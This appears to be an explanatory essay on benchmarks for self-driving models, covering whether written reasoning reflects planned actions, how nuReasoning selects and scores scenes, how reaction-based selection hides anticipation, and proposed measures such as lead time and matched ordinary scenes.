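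When a model's written actions disagreed with its plan, the written actions were usually better. The researchers turned the written actions into paths with a simple model of a car's motion, and the average score improved for eight of the ten models. One section title describes the reasoning as "usually right", which is too strong because most of the improved scores were still between 3.5 and 4.6 out of 10, so the written actions were not necessarily good.

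The exceptions were Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, whose plans scored higher than their written actions. In ReactBench-AD, these models often generated text instructing the car to slow for a pedestrian, but their plans included too little braking. The two results are compatible because a sudden obstacle needs a response that ordinary roadworks do not. The conversion also loses detail, and even the expert driver's actions scored only 5.93 afterwards. This loss puts written actions at a disadvantage against a good plan, which makes the improvement in the other eight models more convincing.

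Removing the reasoning changed the four driving models' scores only slightly. When the researchers made the two Alpamayo models write nonsense, the models' plans remained largely sensible. A written reason that mentions a school is therefore poor evidence that the school made the car slow down.

### The rule for choosing scenes in nuReasoning

*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger collection, which includes a scene only if it involves a change in driving. It has 20,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from the logs of Motional, a company that develops automated cars. Gemini rated more than 100,000 candidate clips from 1 to 10 based on their front-camera images. Human experts then reviewed the clips rated 5 or higher and accepted 81.7% of them.

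An unusual person or object justifies a high rating only if it clearly changes what the car does, such as by making it brake, wait, yield or change lanes. If the car carries on as before, the instructions call for a lower rating. This rule excludes thousands of scenes in which something odd stood harmlessly on the pavement. A marked slowdown because of a blocked view can still count.

Gemini also wrote the reasons for the car's decisions, and experts then checked and corrected them. Huang and colleagues gave Gemini the path the car later took and told it to treat that path as the truth. If the camera images seemed to conflict with the path, Gemini had to interpret the scene so that it justified what the car did. If a car passed a school too fast, the data could therefore include a plausible reason for keeping that speed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight may bias the reasons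 and that the reasons do not record why the car acted as it did.

The planning score also favours the recorded response:

score = N·D·(0.3·E + 0.2·C + 0.5·L)

N drops to zero if the car causes a collision with a moving road user, and D drops to zero if it leaves the drivable area. E measures the car's progress relative to the recorded car's, C measures comfort, and L measures how close the plan ends to the recorded position. L is 1 if the plan ends within a metre of that position and 0 if it ends eight metres or more away.

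Suppose the recorded car moved over to pass some parked vans while holding 25 mph. A plan that follows the same line but slows at 1 m/s² ends 12.5 metres behind the recorded car, having made 78% of its progress. Even with full marks for safety and comfort, that plan scores about 0.43, while a copy of the recorded drive scores 1. If the recorded driver had slowed, slowing would score higher under the same formula.

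Training on the written reasons raised the score of the researchers' own model from 65.0 to 73.1 out of 100. It reached that score without writing reasons while driving, and a version that did write them took about eight times as long and scored no higher. Part of the gain came from ending closer to the recorded position, so the gain alone does not show that the model anticipated more.

### When good anticipation leaves nothing to find

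Selecting scenes by a visible change in driving can exclude the best examples of anticipation. Two drivers might each approach a row of parked cars with a child behind it. One has been slowing gradually since the start of the street and is doing 15 mph when the child steps out well ahead, so she only has to ease off the accelerator slightly for the child to cross. The other arrives at 30 mph, brakes hard and swerves. A search for strong reactions will find the second driver but may miss the first.

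The effect on a dataset can be large. Suppose 1,000 drivers meet this scene and 800 of them slow early. If the search keeps 10% of the early responses and 90% of the late ones, the dataset will contain 80 early responses and 180 late ones. Late responses would make up 20% of the real encounters but 69% of the dataset.

This bias helps in teaching a car to react, since ordinary logs contain so little late braking, but it hinders teaching anticipation. If a car should have slowed for a ball but drove straight past it, the search may also discard that scene because the ball did not change the car's behaviour.

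A driver who slows outside a school usually meets no hazard. Gemini rated the nuReasoning clips from one front-camera image per second, and it could easily have classed such a drive as normal. WOD-E2E's searches look for hidden pedestrians, but the scored plan begins once the event is visible and the recorded car is already responding. The model being scored also receives the car's previous four seconds of movement, so it may continue a slowdown the car had already begun.

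### What to report besides the average

Reporting results for each kind of situation reveals some of what the average hides. The 11 categories in WOD-E2E help, but scenes with people directing traffic are only part of the construction category, so results for those scenes are averaged with others, as are those for SemanticPlan's police scenes. Small categories also make failure rates uncertain. WOD-E2E's 1,505 test scenes average about 137 per category, and if a model failed in 10% of 137 scenes, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 6% to 16%.

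Reviewers already judge late reactions and needless braking separately before combining them into one rating. Waymo could publish both deductions for each rated path, which would help developers see whether a model's plans resemble paths marked down for reacting late or for braking needlessly.

The time at which slowing began needs its own measure. Let t_e be the exposure time and t_s the time at which the car first slows because of the cue. The lead time is

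L = t_e − t_s

This time is positive for anticipation and negative for reaction. If the person never appears, an evaluator can measure it from when the car reaches the hiding place.

The evaluator has to start the test several seconds before exposure to find t_s. The recordings often include this footage. nuReasoning, for example, keeps ten seconds before each decision, but WOD-E2E would need new ratings for those earlier moments. An open-loop test can then show whether the model plans to slow from each recorded position, but measuring its speed at the hiding place still requires a closed-loop test.

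Scoring plans on lead time alone would reward a car that drove very slowly everywhere, so the evaluator also needs ordinary scenes that match the rare ones, such as the same street when the school is closed or the same crosswalk without a truck beside it. Fleet companies drive many streets often enough to find such pairs, and editing images can produce others.

Two models could have the same average score on the rare scenes even if only one of them responds mainly to the cue. Suppose both slow before the hazard is visible in 60% of the scenes with a cue. If one also slows in 5% of the matched ordinary scenes and the other in 55%, the second is cautious almost regardless of the cue.
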